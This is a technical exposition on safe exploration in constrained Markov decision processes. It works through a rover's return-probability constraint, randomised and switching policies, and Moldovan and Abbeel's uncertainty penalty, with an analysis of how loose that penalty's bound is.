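Without the return constraint, some optimal policy would be deterministic, always taking the same action in each state. This example has two deterministic policies. Surveying forever earns 10 and has a return probability of 1, while entering at once earns 90 and has a return probability of 0.1. At δ = 0.9, surveying forever is safer than the constraint requires, and entering at once violates it. Randomising between the two actions gives the values in between, and the best policy has a return probability of exactly 0.9.

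With a single safety constraint, an optimal policy also needs to choose randomly in at most one state, and only between two actions there. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of the permitted region, where the number of non-zero unknowns is at most the number of equations plus the number of binding inequalities. In the return program, that limit is the number of states plus one. Each state the agent visits uses at least one non-zero unknown, so if the agent visits every state, at most one state can have two. If it doesn't visit every state, the same argument works after removing the unvisited ones.

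Suppose instead that the rover tosses a biased coin at the start, enters the pit at once with probability 1/9, and otherwise surveys forever. This lottery has an expected reward of 90/9 + 80/9, or about 18.9, and a return probability of 0.1/9 + 8/9 = 0.9. It has the same occupancy measure as the policy that enters with probability 1/81 at each step, so both are the same point in the linear program, although they behave very differently over one long run.

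Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, prove a general result of this kind for undiscounted processes with an absorbing end state. Under mild conditions, a problem with J constraints has an optimal solution that mixes the occupation measures of at most J+1 deterministic policies. Recall corresponds to the end state here, and with one constraint, two policies are enough.

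Main and Randour (2025) show in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* that in a wide range of problems, randomness is useful only for balancing objectives. In their example, a commuter chooses between a bicycle and a train that a strike may delay. The commuter wants more than a 90 per cent chance of arriving on time and an average journey of less than 27 time units. No deterministic plan achieves both, but choosing at random between two plans does. One plan always waits for the train, and the other tries the train twice before taking the bicycle.

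A rover with a clock can do nearly as well without randomness. If it surveys for 21 steps and enters the pit on the 22nd, it is home at recall with probability 1 − 0.9^22, or about 0.902, and earns about 18.75. Entering one step earlier would reduce the return probability to about 0.89, which is too low. The random policy earns slightly more because it can adjust the risk continuously rather than in whole steps.

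### Several goals, and policies that switch between them

The return program belongs to a family of problems in which an agent must reach several targets, each with its own required probability. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) solves these problems with flow equations like those above, but without discounting. The unknowns are the expected numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state, and the probability of reaching a target is the total flow into it.

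Their simplest example has three actions. The first reaches target 1 with probability 0.6 and never reaches target 2, the second reaches target 2 with probability 0.8 and never reaches target 1, and the third reaches each with probability 0.5. An agent that needs a 0.55 chance of reaching target 1 can toss a fair coin to choose between the first and third actions, which leaves a 0.25 chance of reaching target 2. Varying the required probability traces out a trade-off curve, as varying δ did for the pit. Etessami and colleagues show that computing one point on such a curve takes polynomial time, but that the number of corners on the whole curve can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states. They also show how to approximate the curve efficiently, which is enough for most purposes.

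Adding two final states, "got back" and "lost", puts the return requirement in this form. At each step, the agent is recalled with probability 1−γ. If it is recalled in state s, it goes to "got back" with probability v*(s) and to "lost" otherwise. The agent must reach "got back" with probability at least δ.

Recall also keeps the expected visit counts in step two finite, because every run in the return program ends. In the problem Etessami and colleagues study, which has no discounting, an agent may stay in one place forever, making the expected number of visits infinite. They therefore first remove every state from which the agent can't reach any target. They then show that if some strategy meets the required probabilities, so does one that depends only on the current state and always keeps some chance of reaching a target.

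Their result that the agent can choose its best action from the current state alone relies on the targets being absorbing. If the agent can visit one target and then continue to another, its best action may depend on where it has already been. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) studies such problems for tasks that can be completed in a finite number of steps, such as visiting region A and then region B.

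In the paper's small example, the agent should reach a goal as often as possible while having at least a 0.9 chance of visiting a checkpoint. It starts in one of two states with equal probability.

- At start 1, action u leads permanently to the goal. Action v reaches a checkpoint with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. From this checkpoint, the agent returns to start 1.
- At start 2, action u leads permanently to the goal, and action v leads permanently to another checkpoint.

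At start 1, the best policy is to repeat v until the agent has visited the checkpoint and then take u, which achieves both aims with certainty. At start 2, the agent has to choose between the two aims, so it takes u with probability 0.2 and v with probability 0.8. Its chance of reaching the goal is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and its chance of visiting a checkpoint is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. A policy that never randomises has to take v at start 2 and reaches the goal with probability only 0.5.

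Memory affects the time more than the probabilities here. A policy that depends only on the current state can never achieve both aims with certainty at start 1, but it can come arbitrarily close by choosing u very rarely. If it chooses u with probability 0.001, it still meets the checkpoint requirement, and its overall chance of reaching the goal is about 0.595. It then makes about 1,000 decisions at start 1 before heading for the goal, compared with about 11 for the policy with memory.

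Xuan and Wang prove that an optimal policy needs at most three modes. It follows one randomised rule until it reaches either target, then switches to the rule most likely to reach the other. If the state also records which targets the agent has visited, the policy depends only on this larger state, and a linear program can find it. The method has the same two steps as Moldovan and Abbeel's. It first computes the highest probability of reaching the remaining target from each state (v* is the same quantity for home), then uses these probabilities as fixed weights in the flow program.

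In a test on a 4-by-5 grid with cells that trap the agent, the policy randomised in only one cell at every required level. Each linear program took about 0.002 seconds.

Moldovan and Abbeel's agent also switches between policies, but an outside event, the recall, triggers the switch. Before the recall, its chance of return depends only on where it is, so its outbound policy needs no record of the past. A rover that had to collect a sample before coming home would need to record whether it had the sample.

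### Why long-run averages can fail

A planner might want to omit the recall time, for example if the rover is meant to operate indefinitely. The obvious change is to replace discounted counts with long-run frequencies, the fraction of time the agent spends taking each action in each state over an endless run. The frequencies sum to 1, and the flow into each state equals the flow out.

This works if every deterministic policy leads to a single closed region, a set of connected states that the agent never leaves after entering. With several closed regions, these equations would allow a plan that puts the agent in a region it can't reach from its starting state. The usual program therefore adds a second set of unknowns, which describe how the agent gets from the start to each region. The planner computes the policy from the frequencies in states where they are positive, and from the added unknowns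 in the other states.

*Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (Atia, Beckus and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem that Kallenberg found with this method in 1983. Once the program includes constraints on the frequencies, the policy read off its solution may not produce the planned frequencies. In the paper's example, the agent starts in one state and the plan divides its time equally between that state and another. But the only action with a positive frequency in either state is to stay, so the resulting policy never leaves the starting state.

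The survey-or-pit example fails in the same way. If the rover must spend at least 0.9 of its time at home, the best plan is to spend 0.9 of the time surveying and 0.1 in the pit, which earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 per step. The rover enters the pit at most once, so the share of steps on which it enters is zero over an endless run. Division then gives a zero chance of entering, so the rover surveys forever and earns 1 per step.

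That rover is safe, but the error can also make a policy unsafe. Suppose a rover starts in a crater, where it earns 10 per step, and can move to a rim, where it earns 1 per step, but cannot return. If it must spend at least 0.9 of its time on the rim, the program's solution again assigns 0.1 of the time to the crater and 0.9 to the rim. The only action with a positive frequency in the crater is to stay, so the rover never leaves and spends no time on the rim.

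No fixed rule can achieve these plans, so a better way of reading off the policy would not help. A rover with the same probability of entering the pit at each step will almost surely enter it eventually, unless that probability is zero. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, prove that the loss from using a fixed rule can be almost total. In their example, the agent can wait or make an attempt. Each attempt has a 0.1 chance of producing an outcome, which is a hazard with probability β and the goal with probability 1−β. The chance of ending in the hazard must be at most β(1−β).

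Any fixed rule that ever makes an attempt ends in the hazard with probability β, which exceeds the limit. The only permitted fixed rule is to wait forever, so it never reaches the goal. The agent can do much better with a lottery at the start, choosing to keep trying with probability 1−β and otherwise to wait forever. This meets the limit exactly and reaches the goal with probability (1−β)², which is 0.81 for β = 0.1 and approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

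Omidi and colleagues construct such lotteries from the linear program using a method from Krass and Vrieze. The agent starts with a rule derived from the added unknowns and switches, at a random moment, to a rule derived from the long-run frequencies. In a six-state example where the agent must avoid a hazard with probability at least 0.85, the starting rule alone reaches the goal with probability 0.59 but avoids the hazard with probability only 0.81. The later rule alone avoids the hazard with probability 0.96 but reaches the goal with probability only 0.38. Switching between them reaches the goal with probability 0.54 and avoids the hazard with probability exactly 0.85. The agent needs one bit of memory to record whether it has switched. In the survey-or-pit plan, this method makes the rover enter the pit at once with probability 0.1 and otherwise survey forever.

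Atia and colleagues keep to fixed rules but restrict which ones the planner may consider. Every allowed policy must end up in the parts of the environment that no action can leave, and for these policies the planned frequencies are correct. This suits many maintenance and routing problems, but not the return problem. In the survey-or-pit example, the pit is the only such part, so every allowed policy ends there.

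Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, compare the policies that different problems with one constraint require.

| Problem | Is a fixed randomised rule enough? | Is a lottery over fixed deterministic rules enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted totals | Yes | Yes |
| Reaching absorbing targets | Yes | Yes |
| Reaching a target while limiting the risk of a hazard | No | Yes |
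| Long-run averages | No | Yes |
| Visiting places infinitely often | No | Only with an extra bit of memory |

Reaching two targets differs from avoiding a hazard in what happens if the agent never moves. Waiting forever reaches neither target, so the agent never needs to do it. But waiting forever does avoid a hazard, and an optimal policy may have to do it in some runs and not in others. Staying at home likewise meets the requirement in the return problem.

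The discounted program avoids the failure because every run ends. In the survey-or-pit example, the optimal probability of entering the pit at each step is (1−γ)(1−δ)/(γδ), provided this is at most 1. For δ = 0.9, it is 1/81 when γ = 0.9 and about 1 in 9,000 when γ = 0.999. When runs are expected to last longer, the probability per step must be smaller to keep the same chance of being in the pit at recall. As γ approaches 1, the probability per step falls to zero, so the limiting rule never enters the pit, although every discounted rule in the sequence has a return probability of exactly 0.9.

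## Replacing uncertain dynamics by an average model and a penalty

The two linear programs need a single set of transition probabilities, but an explorer has only a belief β over many environments. Averaging over β gives a single model p, but p treats every retry as independent and so can overestimate the chance of return, as the example of stepping onto an unseen square showed.

Suppose a rover at B is one move from home. In a fraction q of the possible environments the move always works, and in the rest it always fails and leaves the rover at B. A return policy that keeps trying gets home with probability q. But in the average model, the return value at B satisfies v = q·1 + (1−q)·v, which gives v = 1 for any q above 0.

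Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) show in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* that the average model gives the correct average value under two conditions. The agent's uncertainty about each move must be independent of its uncertainty about every other move, and no run may visit a state twice. The rover breaks the second condition each time it fails and ends up back at B.

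Luis and colleagues call that condition non-restrictive for runs of limited length, because including the step number in the state rules out repeat visits. For the rover, this violates the first condition instead. The attempts at steps 1 and 2 now count as different moves, but they succeed or fail together, so their uncertainties are no longer independent.

### The exact correction

Moldovan and Abbeel's Lemma 3 states exactly how much the average model gets wrong. Fix a policy π and let V_P(s) be its expected total reward from state s in environment P. On the return leg, this is the probability of getting home. Let W(s) = E_β[V_P(s)] be its average over the belief, which is the number the planner wants. Define the correction

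σ^π(s,a) = Σ_s' E_β[(P(s'|s,a) − p(s'|s,a))·V_P(s')].

By the lemma, W(s) is the value of π in the average model when the reward for each action is r(s,a) + σ^π(s,a), where r is the average reward under the belief. The proof takes four steps.

1. In each environment, V_P(s) = Σ_a π(a|s)·[R(s,a) + Σ_s' P(s'|s,a)·V_P(s')], where R is the reward in that environment.
2. Averaging over the belief turns the left side into W(s) and R into r. It also leaves the terms E_β[P(s'|s,a)·V_P(s')], each an average of a product of two uncertain quantities.
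3. Writing P as p + (P − p) splits each of these terms into p(s'|s,a)·W(s') and E_β[(P − p)·V_P(s')]. Summed over s', the second parts are σ^π(s,a).
4. Hence W(s) = Σ_a π(a|s)·[r(s,a) + σ^π(s,a) + Σ_s' p(s'|s,a)·W(s')]. This is the equation for the value of π in the average model with the corrected rewards. If the equation has only one solution, W is that value.

Since P − p averages to zero, each term of the correction is a covariance between the chance of landing in s' and the value of being there. The correction is negative if a move is more likely to lead to a state in environments where that state has lower value.

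At B, for example, the rover stays put only in environments where B is a dead end, so the correction is −q(1−q) per attempt. In the average model, the expected number of attempts is 1/q, so the total correction is −(1−q), which lowers the return value from 1 to the correct value, q. With q = 0.8, the correction is −0.16 for each of 1.25 expected attempts, or −0.2 in total.

The correction can also be positive. In the earlier example of two climbs that either both work or both fail, the average model gave a return probability of ¼ instead of ½. The first climb leads to the ledge only in environments where the second climb also works, so its correction is +¼, which brings the total to ½.

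### Whether the equation has only one solution

Step 4 depends on uniqueness. The difference Δ between W and the value in the corrected average model satisfies

Δ(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s' p(s'|s,a)·Δ(s').

Moldovan and Abbeel observe that this is the value equation of an MDP without rewards, and conclude that Δ must be zero because such an equation has only one solution. This is correct on the outbound leg, where the transition probabilities are γp. The largest |Δ(s)| is then at most γ times itself, so it must be zero.

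The argument fails on the return leg, which has no discount factor, because any number again solves the equation at a trap.

The lemma still holds in a finite environment, but the proof needs an extra step. If π has no chance of reaching home from some state in the average model, then it has no chance of reaching home from there in any environment with positive weight, because an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if every number with positive weight is zero. The true average is therefore 0 at that state and at every state that π can reach from it. All the corrections there are 0, and so is Δ. From any other state, a run in the average model eventually arrives either at home or in one of these states. Δ is zero in both cases, so it is zero everywhere.

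*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the same repair for the probability of reaching a target. For a fixed policy, the equation has exactly one solution once every state that cannot reach the target is given the value 0. The paper also shows that this is not enough when the planner chooses the policy to maximise that probability. Suppose a rover can either wait or try a ramp that leads home with probability 0.6 and otherwise strands it. The equation is then v = max(v, 0.6), and every number from 0.6 upwards solves it, even though the rover can reach home. The planner still has to pick the smallest non-negative solution, as it did when the dynamics were known.

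### A bound that does not depend on the policy

The exact correction is no use in a linear program because it depends on V_P, which depends on the policy the planner is trying to find. Computing the correction also means evaluating that policy in every possible environment. Moldovan and Abbeel's Theorem 2 replaces the correction with a number that the planner can compute in advance.

The theorem requires only that V_P(s) lie between 0 and 1 for every policy, state and environment, as any probability does. Consider one term, (P − p)·V_P(s'). If P is at least p, the term is at least 0. If P is less than p, the term is negative, but it is lowest when V_P(s') = 1, so it is at least P − p. In both cases it is at least min(0, P − p). Summing over the next states and averaging over the belief gives the uncertainty penalty:

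σ(s,a) = Σ_s' E_β[min(0, P(s'|s,a) − p(s'|s,a))] ≤ σ^π(s,a).

Using σ instead of σ^π can only lower the rewards in the average model, so the resulting value is a lower bound on W for every policy. The planner can use the same σ for all policies.

If P and p are full probability distributions, the penalty σ(s,a) is minus the expected value, under the belief, of the total variation distance between them. This distance is the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Since P and p each sum to 1, P exceeds p on some next states by as much in total as it falls short on the others, and the distance equals that amount.

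The correct penalty uses min(0, ·), as in Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm. Their theorem has max(0, ·) in the conference proceedings, but a revised version corrects it. With max, the penalty would be a bonus, and the lower bound on the return probability from B would be 1.4 at q = 0.8.

The planner can compute σ(s,a) using only its belief about that one move, without listing whole environments. The bound holds however the unknowns are correlated, so it is no tighter when correlations make the agent safer, as when a ridge is passable either in both directions or in neither.

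### Ignorance and known randomness

Luis and colleagues point out that the average model mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Even if every environment in the belief is deterministic, the average model is random, because it represents the agent's ignorance as chance. The penalty separates the two kinds, since it is zero for any move whose probabilities the agent knows, however random the outcome. For such a move, P equals p in every environment.

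The following three slopes all have an average success rate of 0.8 per attempt, and a failed attempt leaves the rover at the foot. The average model alone gives each slope a return value of 1.

| What the rover believes about the slope | Penalty per attempt | True return probability | Penalised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The success rate is 0.9 or 0.7, equally likely | −0.1 | 1 | 0.875 |
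| Attempts always succeed (80 per cent) or never do (20 per cent) | −0.32 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

A rover that keeps trying will get up the second slope whatever the true success rate is, so the exact correction is zero. But the penalty depends only on how far the possible distributions are from their average, not on whether the difference affects the rover's ability to get home.

### The penalised program

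The return requirement involves uncertain dynamics twice, on the way out and on the way back, so Moldovan and Abbeel apply the theorem twice.

They start with the outbound leg. In each environment, the chance of return is the expected discounted total of a reward of (1−γ)·V_P(s) per step, where V_P(s) is now the chance of getting home from s under the return policy. This reward is itself uncertain, and it is correlated with the transitions. That does no harm, because rewards enter the proof of the lemma only through their averages. The discounted transition probabilities are γP, which makes the penalty γσ(s,a). If x is the occupancy measure of the outbound policy in the average model, then

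chance of return ≥ Σ x(s,a)·[(1−γ)·W(s) + γσ(s,a)].

The averages W(s) are still unknown. The second application, to the return leg, replaces each W(s) with a lower bound v(s), computed in the average model with a penalty of σ(s,a) for each move on the way home. Since x is never negative, this replacement can only lower the right-hand side, so the inequality still holds.

The planner can now proceed in two steps, as it did when the dynamics were known. Step one finds the return values:

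minimise Σ v(s)

subject to

- v(home) = 1
- v(s) ≥ 0 for every state s
- v(s) ≥ σ(s,a) + Σ_s' p(s'|s,a)·v(s') for every action at every state other than home

Step two finds the outbound policy:

maximise Σ x(s,a)·[r(s,a) + ξ(s,a)]

subject to

- Σ_a x(s',a) = 1[s' = home] + γ Σ x(s,a)·p(s'|s,a) for every state s'
- Σ x(s,a)·[(1−γ)·v(s) + γσ(s,a)] ≥ δ
- x(s,a) ≥ 0 for every state and action

The second program has the same number of unknowns and constraints as before, and only the weights in the safety constraint are different. If the belief contains a single environment, σ is zero and both steps reduce to the exact method.

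Moldovan and Abbeel's version of step one omits the condition v(s) ≥ 0. Without it, a rover that can make only uncertain moves and has no way home would accumulate penalties forever, and its return value would fall without limit. That value would still be a valid but useless lower bound. Since no probability is below 0, a planner can raise negative values to 0 without weakening the guarantee.

In step two, x counts visits in the average model, and the real averages may differ. If the outbound route includes an uncertain climb, the rover gets past it after a few attempts in the average model, but in some environments it would stay at the foot until recall. The term γσ(s,a) covers the effect of these differences on the return probability, but it uses up much of the permitted risk. At δ = 0.98, the penalties and any shortfall in the return values may add up to at most 0.02. A single outbound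 attempt at a move like the one from B, with q = 0.8, adds a penalty of about 0.32, so the program can include it in only about one run in sixteen.

The objective has no such correction. It totals rewards and exploration bonuses in the average model, which may overstate how much the rover will explore. An error in these totals can make exploration less efficient, but it doesn't affect the bound on the return probability.

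### The one-move example completed

At B, there are two possible next states, home and B itself. The move works in a fraction q of the environments, and there the total variation distance from the average is 1−q. In the remaining fraction, 1−q, the distance is q. The penalty is therefore

σ = −[q(1−q) + (1−q)q] = −2q(1−q),

which is twice the exact correction. With 1/q expected attempts, the total penalty is 2(1−q) and the penalised return value is 2q−1. At q = 0.8, the average model gives 1, the true probability is 0.8, and the penalised value is 0.6.

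Half of the penalty comes from the environments where the move never works. This half is exact, because the rover ends up at B, worth 0, when the average model would mostly have sent it home, worth 1. The other half comes from the environments where the move always works. There the rover lands at home more often than average and at B less often, but both are worth 1, so no value is lost. The bound still includes a penalty because it assumes that any departure from the average moves probability from states worth 1 to states worth 0.

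Moldovan and Abbeel show the consequences in a grid world where a rover that steps east can get back only over an unseen square like the one described earlier. The rover does not step east at δ = 1 but does once δ is 0.6 or lower, although the true return probability is 0.8. They note that the method overestimates the probability of failure by a factor of two in this case. With their setting of γ = 0.99, a rover that steps onto B at once and waits there has a true return probability of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.802 and a penalised figure of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.604, so the estimated chance of failure is 0.396 instead of 0.198.

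Because the penalised value is 2q−1, the return value reaches 0.98 only if the move home works in at least 99 per cent of the environments. If it works in half of them or fewer, the penalised value is no better than that of a trap.

### The workshop version of 2011

Moldovan and Abbeel first used the penalty in a 2011 workshop paper, as the simpler of two ways around a problem they called policy coupling. The problem is to find a single policy that maximises an expected total under one belief while keeping another expected total, possibly under a different belief, above a bound. They state that this is NP-hard in general but becomes a linear program when the transition probabilities are known.

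Their main idea was to treat the transition probabilities as known and equal to p, and to add Σ_s' (P − p)·V_P(s') to the rewards. Averaged over the belief, this term is the correction of Lemma 3. The corrected model has the right value for the policy used to compute the correction, and the right rate of change as the occupancies vary. It is therefore a first-order approximation, accurate for small changes of policy.

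This suggests an iterative method. The planner starts with any policy, computes its correction, solves the linear program with that correction, and repeats with the new policy. If the policy stops changing, it is a solution. Moldovan and Abbeel report that this method worked on some simple problems but that in general it oscillates among policies that may be arbitrarily bad.

The rover at B can produce such an oscillation. Let q = 0.8, and suppose the rover can also take a ramp that leads home with probability 0.9 in every environment and otherwise strands it. Suppose too that the planner maximises only the chance of return.

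1. The starting policy always takes the ramp. B is then worth 0.9 in every environment, so the correction for attempting the uncertain move is zero. With no correction, repeated attempts have a value of 1, and the planner switches to them.
2. Under the new policy, B is worth 1 or 0 depending on the environment, and the correction is −0.16 per attempt. Repeated attempts now have a value of 0.8, and the planner switches back to the ramp.

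The method alternates between these two policies forever. A better policy nearly always attempts the move but occasionally takes the ramp. If the move works, the rover almost certainly uses it to get home, and if it doesn't, the rover eventually takes the ramp. Its chance of return can be made as close as desired to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. A small shift from the ramp towards the uncertain move improves the policy, but the iteration switches to the move entirely.

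Moldovan and Abbeel therefore limited how far the occupancies may move in each round. If the limit applies to the straight-line distance and shrinks as 1/i in round i, the method converges to a local optimum, but each round requires solving a quadratic program. Limiting the sum of the absolute differences, or the largest one, keeps the problem linear, and they found that both worked well in practice. However, they could not control the number of rounds, and in most cases each round would require estimating the corrections from a large sample of environments. They suggested processing the samples in parallel on rented computers.

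The second solution avoids iteration. If every value lies between a lower limit L and an upper limit U, then

(P − p)·V_P(s') ≥ max(0, P − p)·L + min(0, P − p)·U,

and the right-hand side doesn't depend on the policy. With L = 0 and U = 1, its sum over the next states, averaged over the belief, is the penalty σ. The problem is then a single linear program, about as hard to solve as planning on a known map, and Moldovan and Abbeel expected it to handle 10,000 states or more. In the example with the ramp, this program values repeated attempts at 0.6 and chooses the ramp. It misses the policies that come close to 0.98, but its figure of 0.9 is correct for the policy it returns.

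The 2012 method keeps this bound and adds separate outbound and return policies, with a penalty on each leg. It also fixes the limits at L = 0 and U = 1 for every state, which is more cautious than necessary. On the return leg, home has a value of exactly 1 in every environment, so a planner could set L = U = 1 for home and keep 0 and 1 for the other states. The penalty at B then falls to −q(1−q), and the return value is exactly q. This change doesn't work for home on the outbound leg, because a rover at home may leave again before recall, so its chance of return can be below 1.

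Planners still use the same construction for problems with continuous states. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on the expected cost of a cautious fallback policy, so that the agent can switch to it before exceeding a safety budget. Because finding the worst model consistent with the data is intractable, they simulate the fallback policy in a single central model and add a cost at each step in proportion to the model's uncertainty there. This bounds the worst case over a set of plausible models, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel bound an average over a belief.

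Their penalty per unit of uncertainty includes a factor of γ/(1−γ), which is 99 for γ = 0.99. The factor arises because costs accumulate over a run. An error in predicting the next state can therefore change the total by up to 1/(1−γ) times the largest cost of a single step. A return probability cannot exceed 1 however long the run lasts, so Moldovan and Abbeel's penalty for a single move needs no such factor.

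## Measuring how loose the penalised bound is

The penalised program's estimate of the chance of return is never too high, but it can be far too low. For a single uncertain move home, the penalty of −2q(1−q) per attempt was twice the exact correction because it also included the environments where the move always works. Moldovan and Abbeel found the same factor of two in their grid-world tests.

But halving the penalty would break the guarantee. Suppose a rover slides down a slope into one of two hollows, and the direction of the last dust storm decides both which hollow the rover slides into and which exit the sand has blocked. In half of the environments the rover slides left and the left exit is blocked, and in the other half both happen on the right. With halved penalties, the program would give each hollow a return value of ½, which is correct on average, and the slope a value of ½ −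 ¼ = ¼, even though the rover never gets home. The exact correction for the slide is −½, the same as the full penalty, so a bound that holds in general can't use a smaller penalty.

### How the gap grows with the number of uncertain moves

Suppose the way home consists of k uncertain moves in a row. Each move always works in a fraction q of the environments and never works in the rest. A failed attempt leaves the rover where it was. The rover gets home only in environments where every move works, so if the moves are independent, its true chance is q^k. In the average model, the rover needs an expected 1/q attempts to get past each move, with a total penalty of 2(1−q) per move. The penalised value is therefore 1 − 2k(1−q), or 0 if that is negative.

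The moves may also all depend on one hidden fact, such as whether the rover's wheels grip the local sand. Then they all work or all fail together, so the true chance of return is q however many moves there are. The penalised value is the same as before. The figures below are for q = 0.99.

| Uncertain moves on the way home | True chance, independent moves | True chance, one hidden fact | Penalised value |
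|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 0.778 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.99 | 0 |

For independent moves, the program overstates the chance of failure by a factor that rises slowly from 2 to about 2.5 at k = 50. The factor exceeds 2 because the program adds up the risks of the moves. Fifty risks of 0.01 add up to 0.5, which the program doubles to 1, but the true chance of failure is only 0.395 because a rover that is already stuck can't fail again.

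When the only hidden fact is whether the wheels grip, the program overstates the chance of failure by a factor of 2k for k moves, which is 20 for ten moves and 100 for fifty. The first success shows that the wheels grip, so every later move is certain to work, but the average model still gives each later move a 1 per cent chance of failing. The exact correction is zero for every move except the last, because in any one environment the places before and after each earlier move have the same chance of return, 1 if the wheels grip and 0 if they don't.

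This weakness matters because an explorer relies on correlated beliefs to learn about ground before driving onto it. If the rover updated its belief after the first climb, the other penalties would disappear, but the program has to accept the route before that climb.

The bound can be loose even without retries. Suppose each failed climb strands the rover, so it gets only one attempt at each, and the climbs are independent. The average model then needs no correction, as Luis and colleagues showed, so the whole penalty is slack. For ten such climbs with q = 0.99, the true chance of success is again 0.904, but the penalised value is 0.715. Until the penalised value reaches zero, the program overstates the chance of failure by a factor of 1 + 2q, or nearly three, for any number of climbs.

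### The outbound leg

The rover can incur a penalty at every step on the way out until recall, but on the way home it incurs one only for the uncertain moves on its route. If the penalty is the same size at each step on the way out, the total is γ/(1−γ) times that size, or 999 times when γ = 0.999.

At δ = 0.98, the penalties may add up to at most 0.02, even if the return value is 1 everywhere the rover goes. This allows an average penalty of 0.02/999, or about 0.00002 per step. A move that works in all but one in 100,000 environments uses the full allowance for its step. Moves on known ground incur no penalty, so a rover that spends 99 steps in 100 on such ground can average a penalty of about 0.002 on each remaining step.

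Part of this strictness could come from adding up errors that actually compound. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, study this problem in the standard bound on how far a policy's value can differ between two models. The usual proof adds a new error at each step, so the total misplaced probability can exceed one. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the two models' state distributions, which shrinks by a constant factor at each step and so never falls below zero. They prove the resulting bound is the best possible by constructing two models in which a policy's value differs by exactly that much.

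If every environment is within a total variation distance ε of the average model at every state, their formula limits the error on the outbound leg to γε/(1−γ+γε). For ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.999 this limit is 0.50, whereas simple addition gives 0.999. But for an error of 0.02, the formula raises the permitted ε only from 0.0000200 to 0.0000204. In general it multiplies the permitted ε by 1/δ, an increase of 2 per cent at δ = 0.98 and 43 per cent at δ = 0.7. Better accounting for compounding therefore makes almost no difference to the permitted ε at strict safety levels.

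Most of the outbound slack instead arises because many uncertain moves are harmless. If a rover may slip to either of two squares and can certainly get home from both, the exact correction is zero. The penalty is still nonzero because it depends only on how uncertain the landing place is.

### What the looseness costs

The loose bound usually reduces exploration. In the grid world with the unseen square, stepping east and waiting there had a true return probability of 0.802 and a penalised value of 0.604, so at any safety level between the two the program rejects a policy that meets the requirement. Longer routes lose more exploration. Suppose a rover can reach a valley without risk but has to make ten climbs to get home, all depending on the same sand, and its true chance of return is 0.99. At δ = 0.98 it could go there in every run, but the penalised value is 0.80, so the program sends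 it in only about one run in ten.

The program can also have no solution even when safe policies exist. This can't happen while the agent is at home and can wait there without risk, because waiting has a return probability of 1. But suppose a rover has to keep moving, can certainly get home from every square it might reach, and incurs a penalty of 0.00003 per step because it may slip sideways. With γ = 0.999, the penalties on the outbound leg alone lower the bound to 0.970, so the program has no solution at δ = 0.98.

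The algorithm in the 2012 paper has no step for this case. In their workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel say that the agent should then ignore exploration and maximise the safety objective. This is sensible if the planner can compute the true return probability, but if it maximises the penalised figure, it may choose the more dangerous route. Suppose the rover is already in the valley and can either make the ten climbs or try a ramp once, with a known 0.85 chance of success. The climbs have a penalised value of 0.80, so the planner chooses the ramp and lowers the true chance of return from 0.99 to 0.85. The same can happen in step one of the ordinary program, which also picks the return policy by its penalised value. The reported figure is still a valid lower bound for the chosen policy, but the policy with the highest bound is not always the safest.

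Other conservative methods have the same difficulty. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) limits the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a set amount, using an inequality that needs only the mean and variance of the cost. To keep that probability below 2 per cent, the inequality requires the mean to be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. About two would be enough for a normal distribution, but Tangri and Calliess found that assuming normality underestimated the risk in their experiments. Their condition therefore permits fewer policies than the original requirement.

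When no policy close to the current one meets the condition, Tangri and Calliess's method takes a recovery step. If the step can't bring the expected cost within the limit, it reduces that cost as far as possible. Otherwise, it keeps the expected cost within the limit and reduces the bound on violations. They state that no type of update, including the normal one, guarantees that the new policy meets the original requirement.

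### Ways to tighten the bound

The cheapest improvement is to replace the limits of 0 and 1 on the return probability with limits for each state, L(s) and U(s). The workshop paper's inequality then gives the penalty

σ(s,a) = Σ_s' { L(s')·E_β[max(0, P − p)] + U(s')·E_β[min(0, P − p)] }.

Setting both limits, L and U, to 1 at home on the return leg makes the one-move bound exact, as before. For ten moves with retries, it raises the bound only from 0.80 to 0.81, because it corrects only the last move. Knowing the traps helps more: in the example where failed climbs strand the rover, also setting U = 0 at places with no way out in any environment raises the bound from 0.715 to 0.819, compared with a true value of 0.904.

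These limits must hold in every environment that is possible under the belief. In the Mars simulation, Moldovan and Abbeel gave the heights normal distributions, under which any height is possible. No slope is certainly open or certainly blocked, so home is the only place with useful limits. A planner could leave out the least likely environments. Bordais and Raskin prove that the best achievable average changes by no more than the total variation distance between the old belief and the new one. Leaving out environments with a total weight of 0.001 therefore lowers the return probability by at most 0.001, which is a twentieth of the 0.02 allowed at δ = 0.98.

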